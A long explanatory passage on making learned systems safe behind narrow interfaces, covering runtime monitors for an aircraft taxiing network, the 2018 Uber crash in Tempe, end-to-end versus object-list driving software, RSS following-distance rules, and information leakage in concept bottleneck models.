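The method takes into account that some errors matter more than others. For instance, the network placed the aircraft on the wrong side of the centreline in only 8 of 7,024 off-centre images, but it classified 211 of the 1,972 images of an aircraft pointing right as pointing left. Weaknesses in the counts also weaken the analysis. None of the 629 far-right images led to an estimate on the left, but with so few images the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but the calculations covered no more than four steps in two hours and left out transitions that never occurred in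 the data.

The analysis also assumes that the images are independent samples from a distribution that never changes, so the model draws a new error from the table at each step. A run of 50 identical errors, caused by a shadow for example, is therefore far more likely on a real taxiway than in the model.

### Darkness and other conditions

Watson and colleagues relax the assumption that conditions never change. They divided the Boeing images into bright and dark ones and built a separate table for each. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images and 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. The errors on the dark images were also lopsided. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight, the network reported "centred, pointing left" 621 times and the correct answer only 499 times. This bias is worse than scattered errors of the same size because it repeatedly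 pushes the aircraft in the same direction.

They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far during two periods of 20 steps each, assuming at least a 0.9 probability that it starts centred and straight.

| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
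| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 0.307 |

A single table would give the pooled figure, which is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Watson and colleagues warn that their models are coarse and that nobody should take the absolute values literally. The large difference between bright and dark is more reliable.

They also derive a limit for runs in which nobody knows the order of light and dark in advance. Suppose that every period starts from a distribution of positions that meets a certain condition, fails with a probability of at most ε, and, if it doesn't fail, ends in a distribution that meets the same condition. Then k periods fail with a probability of at most

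1 − (1 − ε)^k

For bright periods they proved this with ε = 0.01, which gives a limit of about 10 per cent for ten periods and 63 per cent for a hundred. For any mixture of bright and dark, the smallest ε they report is 0.306, which gives a limit of 97 per cent for ten periods, too high to be useful. The rule doesn't require the periods to be independent, because each one has to restore the condition for the next. Within a period, though, the model still draws each error independently.

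Someone must also name the conditions in advance and collect images of each. This analysis covers light and dark, but it has no table for snow on the markings or a freshly painted line in the wrong place, so the calculated risk does not include them.

A runtime monitor may detect some cases that the data don't cover. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from the network's inner layers that detect activity patterns typical of large errors. If an image triggers a rule, the system takes another image, and it stops after a set number of failed attempts. About 82 per cent of the Boeing images pass. Of these, 76 per cent have the correct heading class, up from 70 per cent without the monitor, and 66 per cent have the correct offset band, up from 62 per cent, so many wrong estimates still pass. In the model, the probability of ten failed attempts in a row is about 3 in 100 million. This figure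 again assumes that the attempts are independent, although successive images taken in fog look much alike.

A monitor can also check whether changes in the estimates are physically possible. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s and pointing 10 degrees off the centreline moves 9 cm sideways between images taken ten times a second, so the monitor can reject an estimate that jumps by 2 m. It cannot detect a constant error. If workers have painted a new line 3 m to the side of the old one, the network may follow the new line perfectly. The estimates would then change smoothly and the images would look normal, even though the aircraft was 3 m from where it should be.

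To detect that, the monitor needs another source for the position, such as a satellite receiver. Suppose the receiver is never wrong by more than 2 m, and the monitor stops the aircraft whenever the receiver and the network disagree by more than 2 m. The monitor then catches every offset error above 4 m, though it may miss the misplaced line. The receiver is too coarse to steer by under Boeing's 1.5 m requirement. If a compass limits the heading error to 6 degrees, the earlier formula keeps the aircraft within about 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6 m of the centreline, inside the limit of 8 m. That guarantee no longer depends on the lighting or the paint, but the receiver and the compass are now part of the trusted base.

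## Driving software: object lists, end-to-end networks and safety rules

TaxiNet sends its controller two numbers, which is enough on an empty taxiway. A car in a city also has to avoid other people, so its software needs a description of everyone nearby. Companies disagree about how much that description should contain and whether people should design its form or the system should learn it in training.

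### The object list

The classic design is a pipeline. *Perception*, usually a learned component, turns sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a position, a velocity and a label such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". *Prediction* estimates where the objects will go, and *planning* chooses a path that avoids them.

The object list is a narrow interface. If each entry uses eight 32-bit numbers for the object's label, position, velocity, size and heading, a list of 50 objects holds 12,800 bits, while a two-megapixel colour photograph holds 48 million. The list also limits the types of message it can carry, because engineers choose the labels in advance. Prediction and planning receive only what those labels and numbers can express.

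### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 20 m/s (45 mph) on a dry road with street lighting. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the software's object list at each moment.

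The software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other, and the label determined the object's goal. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually had the goal of continuing along it. The software predicted an object's path from this goal and the object's *tracking history*, its previous positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could extrapolate their motion if it had labelled them as pedestrians continuously. Whenever a label changed, the software treated the object as new and ignored its tracking history.

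| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
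| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. The car was about 107 m away 5.6 seconds before impact, and a car travelling at 20 m/s can stop within 100 m by slowing at only 2 m/s². But the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

### Faults at the interface and elsewhere

The interface's clearest fault was that changing an object's label erased its tracking history. Suppose a person is walking at 1.4 m/s towards the middle of the car's lane. If the software measures her position as 7.0 m from the middle and then, half a second later, as 6.3 m, it can calculate that she will arrive in another 4.5 seconds. If her label changes between the two measurements, the software has only the second position and predicts that she will stay there. Calculating her speed does not require a label, so the software could have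 kept her earlier position when the label changed.

The labels also had too much influence on the prediction. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had stayed the same just long enough for the software to use a little history. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, the usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle there. The software had no goal for a person crossing outside a crosswalk.

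The failure to recognise the pedestrian was a fault in the perception component rather than the interface. The NTSB calls object identification challenging for any such system and concludes that Uber should have managed this limitation with additional layers of safety. A better interface would have reduced the harm from a wrong label, because the prediction component would still have had her previous positions.

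A different part of the software determined how the car reacted to a predicted collision. If avoiding the collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second, the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

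The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began. It hit her at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, removing the delay but keeping both braking limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because braking would have built up too slowly. With the build-up limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If it had braked that hard at once, it would have stopped just short of her.

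The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched it off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed.

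The operator was the last safeguard, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and lists Uber's inadequate oversight among the contributing factors.

Uber had anticipated that people might cross between crosswalks but left the response to the operator. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met such pedestrians, and operator training covered this situation. The braking delay is closer to the trade-off in the forest model, because it protected passengers from an expected nuisance but worsened the response to a real emergency.

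### The case for end-to-end networks

An *end-to-end network* removes the hand-written list. One network, or several trained together, turns sensor readings into a path or steering commands. Training adjusts every part according to how well the final output matches good driving.

Supporters of end-to-end networks argue that an object list discards information the planner could use, for example by giving only the most likely label for each object. Suppose a perception system assigns an object a 40 per cent chance of being a vehicle, 35 per cent a bicycle and 25 per cent a pedestrian, and the chances that each would cross the car's path are 0.05, 1 and 50 per cent. The overall chance of a crossing is about 13 per cent. If the list contains only the label "vehicle", the planner's estimate falls to 0.05 per cent. A planner that slows down for any risk above 0.1 per cent would then not slow down,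 though it would have done so with the full probabilities. Passing on all three probabilities would prevent this particular loss and add only a few numbers to the list.

Other losses are harder to predict. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. The officer's position and velocity do not convey what the gestures mean. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a planner given only the locations of free space could drive straight past. Engineers could add labels for hand signals and fires, but they would have to anticipate each case first.

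Errors can also compound from one module to the next. If perception, prediction and planning each handle 99 per cent of situations correctly and their errors are independent, all three are right in about 97 per cent. Training the modules together can help because later ones learn to correct the errors of earlier ones, although it cannot restore information that perception never captured. If perception consistently reports a 40 m gap as 42 m, a planner trained on true distances will brake late, but one trained on perception's output can learn to brake sooner.

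Separate training may also reward accuracy that matters little for driving. If a perception network is trained to minimise its average position error, an error in locating a parked car 80 m away counts as much as an equal error in locating a pedestrian in front of the bumper. Training on the driving itself gives more weight to errors that affect the car's path.

Waymo also writes that separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights become unmaintainable as a system grows. It favours a few large models that learn from data what is relevant. These are reasons to expect a wider interface to improve driving, but measuring the gain would require comparing two systems that differ only in that interface. Neither Waymo's two posts nor the 2025 case for separate modules by Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, includes such a comparison.

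### What a list makes possible

Engineers and investigators can both read an object list. The software had recorded its label for the woman, so the NTSB could establish that it had classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. If an end-to-end network had caused the crash, the investigators would have had the sensor data, the steering commands and, between them, millions of numbers with no agreed meaning.

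An object list also makes faults easier to repair. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes, and removed the braking delay. Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a later version, and reported that this version labelled the woman correctly at about 88 m and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. At 20 m/s, a car covers 80 m in 4 seconds, which is enough distance to stop by slowing at 2.5 m/s². Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash it had already studied, and the later version contained other changes, so the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the history. But it suggests that a system with an object list could have handled this case.

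An object list also makes testing easier. Engineers can run a new perception module on recorded drives and compare its list with the correct one, because the sensor data depends little on which module is running. They cannot test planning this way, since other drivers react to what the car does. With an object list, engineers can also replace perception and keep the planner, provided the new module meets the old contract. In a system that passes learned numbers between its parts, retraining one part can change what those numbers mean, so the next part may need retraining too.

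Waymo's architecture combines the two approaches. Its components exchange *embeddings*, long lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training, and error signals pass back through the whole system while it learns. The same model also produces objects, their attributes and a map of the road, which Waymo uses for safety checks, simulation and evaluation. The checks therefore rely on a narrow interface even though the driving network has a wide one. As a result, the object list may omit something that influenced the driving, such as a pattern in the embeddings that made the network brake.

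### A rule for following distance

A fixed rule can limit a learned driving system however the system arrives at its plan. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from Mobileye, proposed the best-known set of such rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

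The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b or harder. The front car never brakes harder than B.

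Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response takes 1 second, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, and the braking rates are 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. The rear car first covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 22²/8 = 60.5 m. The front car stops within 20²/16 = 25 m. The safe distance is therefore

21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m

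or nearly three seconds of driving.

If the distance falls below this minimum, RSS requires a *proper response*. The rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. Each time the distance becomes unsafe, the car still has enough room for the proper response, which ends with either a safe distance or a stationary car. The argument resembles the one for Simplex, with braking as the backup, but the guarantee also depends on how another driver behaves.

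The rule applies to one pair of cars at a time, which keeps the calculation fast. The software finds the highest acceleration the rule allows for each nearby car and uses the lowest of these as its limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions could make it impossible to treat each pair separately. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached from behind, it might have to brake for the car ahead and accelerate for the one behind at the same time.

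When two cars drive towards each other, both have to brake, so their stopping distances add up. With the same speeds, response time and acceleration, the safe distance is 183 m if the car on its correct side brakes at 3 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s². *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the same-direction and oncoming cases separately. It assumes that a car must stop completely and change gear before moving from one case to the other.

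### What the rule takes for granted

The proof relies on the braking rates, the response time and the measurements of distance and speed. Each row of the table after the first changes one of these, while the rear car keeps a measured gap of 56.5 m.

| Change | Measured gap needed | Speed of the rear car at impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m | No impact |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 6.3 m/s |
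| Sensors overestimate the gap by 5 m | 61.5 m | 6.3 m/s |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 76.7 m | 11.0 m/s |
| Response takes 1.5 s | 73.4 m | 11.6 m/s |

An engineer can protect against harder braking by assuming a larger B, but the car then has to leave a longer gap. In the limit, where the front car can stop instantly, the safe distance rises to 81.5 m. With cars 5 m long, a lane moving at 20 m/s carries about 1,170 cars an hour at a gap of 56.5 m and about 830 at 81.5 m. A computer that responds in 0.2 seconds needs a gap of only 31 m under the original braking rates, which allows about 2,000 cars an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, since they determine what each driver may assume about the others. The values could differ for wet or icy roads, but that would require a way to detect those conditions.

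The rule also depends on the software detecting the other road user. Any rule that took its objects and predicted paths from Uber's list in Tempe would not have detected a conflict until about 1.5 seconds before impact. The Volvo had lidar, radar and cameras, but the extra sensors did not help because the software lost the woman's tracking history after combining their readings.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception statistically. They aim for at most one fatality in a billion hours of driving, and calculate that testing a complete system to that standard would take about 30 billion miles, repeated after every software change. They propose instead to use independent sensing systems and validate them on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded data. This could be enough because, if a dangerous error requires two independent systems to fail in the same hour, each can fail about once in 32,000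 hours and still meet the target, since (1/32,000)² is about one in a billion. About 95,000 hours without a failure would demonstrate that rate for each system with 95 per cent confidence.

The saving depends on the two systems failing independently. If 1 per cent of one system's failures also affect the other, for example because heavy spray blinds both, dangerous errors become about 300 times as frequent as the target allows. Recordings made mostly in good weather would not reveal these shared failures.

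### How current systems divide the work

Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a system with separate learned models for sensing, planning and acting. RSS runs alongside them as fixed logic, because Mobileye believes the system does not need to learn its core safety principles. Mobileye also combines redundant components in a scheme it calls Primary-Guardian-Fallback. A primary system produces an answer, such as where the lane is, and a guardian checks whether the answer is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the answer from a third system, the fallback.

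Mobileye's presentation slides state that if each of the three fails with probability at most ε, independently of the others, the combined error is of order ε². The result is wrong only if at least two fail, so the exact figure is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote among three. If each fails once in a thousand cases, the combination fails about three times in a million. A vote works for yes-or-no questions, but three estimates of a lane's position may all differ slightly, which leaves no majority. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* notes that braking whenever any one sensor signals a need for it would triple the chance of unnecessary braking. The guardian avoids both problems, but the error bound still depends on the failures being independent.

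NVIDIA, which supplies driving software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, uses an end-to-end network for the main driving task and runs a conventional safety system in parallel. NVIDIA says the safety system keeps the car within defined safety parameters, but the company does not explain how the software resolves disagreements between the two. The rule for resolving them belongs to the trusted base. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking partly because the car had no such rule, and after the crash the two companies had to agree on when each system would take priority. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes a similar pairing of end-to-end and conventional software in a car intended for future robotaxis.

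The CLA's system is driver assistance, so a person must supervise it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving also requires the driver's constant attention, according to Electrek, which classes it as level 2 driver assistance. Both systems therefore rely partly on the driver to catch software errors. The operator in Tempe had the same role, for which she had completed three weeks of training.

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car on the road cannot reload and try again. Waymo therefore puts a validation layer between the network and the car. The layer checks each path the network proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject one that risks a collision.

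Waymo describes this validation layer as independent, but also as "AI-based", using techniques such as reinforcement learning. A fixed limit on braking or speed could give a guarantee at the interface, but a learned judgement that a path is safe gives one only if the judgement is correct. In Waymo's 2025 account, the component that generates the car's paths also produces signals for validating them. If the validation layer relies on those signals, it could miss a pedestrian that the path-generating component also missed.

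Waymo and Mobileye both separate slower reasoning from immediate control. Waymo uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, for hints about unusual scenes, but considers it too slow to steer the car. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports that Mobileye is developing a similar division between fast, safety-critical decisions and slower reasoning about context.

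### Evidence from road use and simulation

Waymo reported in 2025, after more than 100 million miles without a driver, that its cars had over 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. By August 2026 its total had passed 200 million miles. This evidence covers a complete service on public roads, but it comes from the company itself. It also doesn't separate the validation layer's contribution from that of the cars' three kinds of sensor and detailed maps. The 200 million miles are about 1/150 of the 30 billion that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated would be needed to verify a target of one fatality in a billion hours. Serious injuries can be measured over fewer miles because they are more common than deaths.

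Simulation adds far more miles, and Waymo uses tens of billions of them to find rare situations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a simulator can be accurate for one driving program and wrong for another. Suppose new software makes an odd manoeuvre once in 100 million cases and confuses the people nearby. If the old software never did this, engineers had no reason to model how people would react. Waymo's simulator lets other road users respond to the car, and the company can compare it with real drives. But the same foundation model underlies the driving software, the simulator and the "critic" that evaluates them, so all three may miss the same problems.

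Independent tests cover only part of the driving task. The CLA received five stars and a top award from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, and NVIDIA presents the award as support for its design. The rating covers protection in a crash and technology that helps prevent one, but it does not measure how often the end-to-end network makes a dangerous choice in city traffic or how often the conventional system catches it. Measuring that would require a record of every disagreement between the two systems and an independent judgement of which one was right.

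## Networks that must pass through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* puts a list of concept scores in the middle of an image classifier, similar to the object list that connects separate modules in a self-driving car. One network takes a photograph and scores a fixed set of named concepts, such as "red wing" and "hooked beak". A second network predicts the label, such as the species of bird, from those scores alone. A person can read the scores to see what led to the prediction, and can correct any that are wrong. Both uses require each score to represent only its own concept, but experiments since 2021 have found that the scores often carry much more information than that.

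### Two networks and three ways to train them

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave an older idea its present form. Each training example consists of an image x, the true concept values c and the true label y. One network turns x into concept scores ĉ, and a second turns ĉ into a label.

In *independent* training, the first network learns to predict c from x, and the second learns to predict y from the true values c. The second network receives the first one's scores only after training. In *sequential* training, engineers train the first network in the same way, then train the second on its scores. In *joint* training, both networks learn at once by minimising

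label error + λ × concept error

where λ determines how much a wrong concept costs relative to a wrong label.

A person can correct a concept during use by replacing its score with the true value, and the second network then recalculates the label. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the X-ray can set "bone spur" to zero and get a new estimate of how severe the arthritis is.

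Koh and colleagues tested this on two tasks, with image networks that are now dated. The first used 36,369 knee X-rays, each with an arthritis grade from 0 to 3 and ten graded concepts such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. The second used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts. They compared the results with those of a standard network without concepts.

| Model | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species, share wrong |
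|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points on the bird task but did not lower it on the knee task. On the knee task, the sequential model needed about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections came from the dataset's own annotations, so the result does not show how well a radiologist's corrections would work in practice.

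When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the knee task, so that training barely penalized wrong concepts, replacing the scores with the true values made the grades slightly worse. The second network had evidently learned to use something in the scores other than the concepts.

### Nominal and actual capacity

Ten yes-or-no concepts carry at most 10 bits, by the same bound that applies to the thermostat's messages. This is the list's *nominal capacity*. But if the second network receives a 32-bit score for each concept instead of a yes or no, the *actual capacity* is up to 320 bits, or about 300 if every score must lie between 0 and 1.

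Identifying one of 200 bird species takes log2(200), or about 7.6 bits, so a single unrounded concept score can encode the species. A score rounded to two decimal places has 101 possible values, or about 6.7 bits, so two are enough. Even if each score must be yes or no, ten of them have 1,024 combinations, about five for every species. Two networks trained together could therefore number the species and pass the number in binary, using concepts such as "hooked beak" and "red wing" as digits.

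Penalising wrong concepts discourages a hidden code but does not rule it out. Suppose each of the 112 bird concepts is wrong in 3 per cent of photographs, about the rate that Koh and colleagues measured. Whether a given concept is wrong can then carry up to 0.19 bits of information. Errors across the whole list could carry up to 22 bits, nearly three times the amount needed to identify the species, even though the list is 97 per cent accurate.

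### Concepts that should have been useless

*Leakage* occurs when the scores carry information about the label beyond what the true concept values carry. The first network can leak information without having an owner who wants it, unlike the service in Lampson's confinement problem. Training can lead the first network to encode extra information in its scores, or the second network can learn to use details that the first passes on by accident.

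Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that concept scores can accidentally carry information beyond the concepts they name. Their model had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both was always no, and a classifier given the true answers could only guess. Yet a sequentially trained model was right 69 per cent of the time, even though its first network was never trained to separate odd from even. An image's score for "is a 4" depends on how closely it resembles a 4, so the two scores together contain rough information about what the image looks like.

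Mahinpei and colleagues then used meaningless concepts, each defined by a random boundary that divides the images into two groups. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, using 0, 1, 6 and 7. With 100 such concepts, a classifier given the true yes-or-no values was right 78 per cent of the time, and one given the scores was right 92 per cent. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the listed concepts are relevant. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar test with deliberately uninformative concepts. Accuracy was high with scores but fell to about 50 per cent when they were converted to yes-or-no answers, as expected for uninformative concepts.

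A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was "yes" if at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but the concept list covered only the first two. When those two have the same sign, they determine the label. Half the time their signs differ and the label depends on the third number, so a guess from the first two is right only half the time. The best possible accuracy from the listed concepts is therefore 75 per cent. Jointly trained models exceeded 90 per cent unless λ was large, because the scores for the first two numbers also carried information about the third.

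Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same effect on the knee X-rays by training models with a single concept each. A classifier given that concept's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, although they had to predict the concept from the image. The best of them almost matched the joint model with all ten concepts, whose error was 0.42. A score nominally about one feature of the knee therefore encoded most of what the network could extract from the X-ray. Independent models had errors much closer to those of the classifier given the true value.

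### Measuring leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as a *conditional mutual information*:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c the true concept values and ĉ the scores, and the vertical bar means "given". H(y | c) is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, for someone who knows the true concepts. H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty that remains once that person also knows the scores. The difference, I(y; ĉ | c), is the information the scores give about the label beyond what the true concepts provide.

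*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example that fits this formula well, using the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. A jointly trained network may score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and the scores for "fur" and "tail" are 0.91 and 0.90 for a cat and the reverse for a dog. The true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about which animal it is, and the scores remove all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit. If the order of the scores is right in only 89 per cent of photographs, the leakage is about half a bit. Anyone reading the scores would see an animal that almost certainly has fur and a tail, and would have no reason to suspect that their order encodes the species.

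Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two uncertainties by training one classifier to predict the label from c and another to predict it from c and ĉ, then comparing their errors. They tested the method mainly on artificial data, where they could set the amount of leakage to 30 levels. The estimate moved in the right direction in nearly all settings, but it depended on the type of classifier, and a few estimates were negative, even though leakage itself is never negative.

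The definition also has a blind spot. The scores come from the image, so they can't add more about the label than the image does:

I(y; ĉ | c) ≤ I(y; x | c)

A concept list is *complete* if the image adds nothing about the label once the true concepts are known. The right-hand side is then zero, so the leakage is zero by definition, whatever the scores encode. Havasi and colleagues consider the full list of 112 bird concepts complete. One of their joint models using that list predicted the right species in 82.1 per cent of photographs but got every concept right in only 0.1 per cent. By this measure, that model would still have zero leakage.

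Other measures compare concepts one at a time, and *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two of them. *Concept-task leakage* is how much more a score reveals about the label than the concept's true value does. *Inter-concept leakage* is how much more two scores reveal about each other than their true values do. A basic concept bottleneck model had values of 0.052 and 0.012. A variant called CEM, which represents each concept by several numbers instead of one, had 0.098 and 0.024. This agrees with *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which argues that richer representations tend to increase leakage. The lowest values, 0.002 and 0, came from a model that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so a value near zero may mean that the concepts were not used in the decision. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences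 mean little.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to pass on yes-or-no answers, called *hard* concepts, instead of *soft* scores. Havasi and colleagues compared the two on the bird photographs. In measuring concept accuracy, they counted a photograph as correct only if all 112 concepts were right, which is far stricter than averaging the accuracy of individual concepts.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
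|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The *autoregressive* model predicts the concepts in order and uses each prediction to help make the next, so it can learn that an animal with fur is unlikely to have scales. Its species accuracy came within one percentage point of the best joint model's, but it needed more computing time. On a second task, predicting a warning score for hospital patients, each pass through the training data took about seven times as long as for a soft model.

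The table probably overstates the benefit of hard concepts, because Havasi and colleagues trained the hard models for 150 to 200 passes through the bird data, compared with 60 for the soft models, and also gave the hard models a larger second network. The effect of correcting concepts is better evidence of leakage. As more predicted concepts were replaced with their true values, label accuracy rose in the independent and hard models but quickly fell in the sequential and joint soft models, because each correction erased the extra information in a concept's score.

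Separate training helps for the same reason. A hidden code is useful only if the second network has learned to decode it. In joint training, both networks can adapt to the code. In sequential training, only the second can, but that was enough for the code to work in the digit experiment. In independent training, the second network trains only on true concept values, so it can't learn to decode a hidden code. Species accuracy in the table is nearly 10 percentage points lower with independent training than with the best joint model.

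When the concept list is incomplete, neither remedy can supply what is missing. Havasi and colleagues therefore add a *side channel*, a set of unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns by itself. They also calculate a completeness score,

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts carry. If an image settles which of four equally likely animals it shows, it provides 2 bits. If the concepts only narrow the choice to two, they provide 1 bit, and C is 0.5. The side channel restored the accuracy that hard models had lost through missing concepts, and corrections still worked, though less well on birds when the model had learned only one or two groups of concepts.

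The side channel at least makes the bypass visible, and the operator can switch it off with some loss of accuracy. But the bird model's channel has 100 yes-or-no entries, enough to encode the species 13 times over. Koh and colleagues also point out that nobody can cleanly correct a concept that the side channel may also represent. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) makes the stronger claim that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and the ability to intervene, which is hard to reconcile with the corrections that Havasi and colleagues measured.

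More recent methods change the training objective or the layout. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises information that passes from the image to the concepts, and reports better concept and label accuracy. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises any difference between what a concept's score reveals about the label and what the concept's true value reveals. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) distributes the concepts over a decision tree. It proves that a tree with m decision points needs about m times as many random concepts as a single list to reliably preserve the differences between classes. The penalties can reduce leakage, but they leave the interface as wide as before, so they give a measured rate of leakage rather than a limit on it.

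### Corrections that make the answer worse

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against trying to remove all leakage. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model with no concept for "scales" will struggle to identify reptiles unless it gets that information some other way. In his view, leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and corrections still help. He proposes encouraging benign leakage by also training the model to predict well when all its concepts are set to their true values.

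People rarely correct all the concepts, however, and correcting only some can make the prediction worse. Suppose a model calculates a knee grade by adding two concept values. The true values are 1 and 2, so the grade should be 3. The first network outputs 2 and 1, and the total is still right because the errors cancel. If a radiologist corrects only the first value, the total falls to 2. Correcting the second value too restores it to 3. If such paired errors are common, correcting one concept makes the model worse on average, even without leakage.

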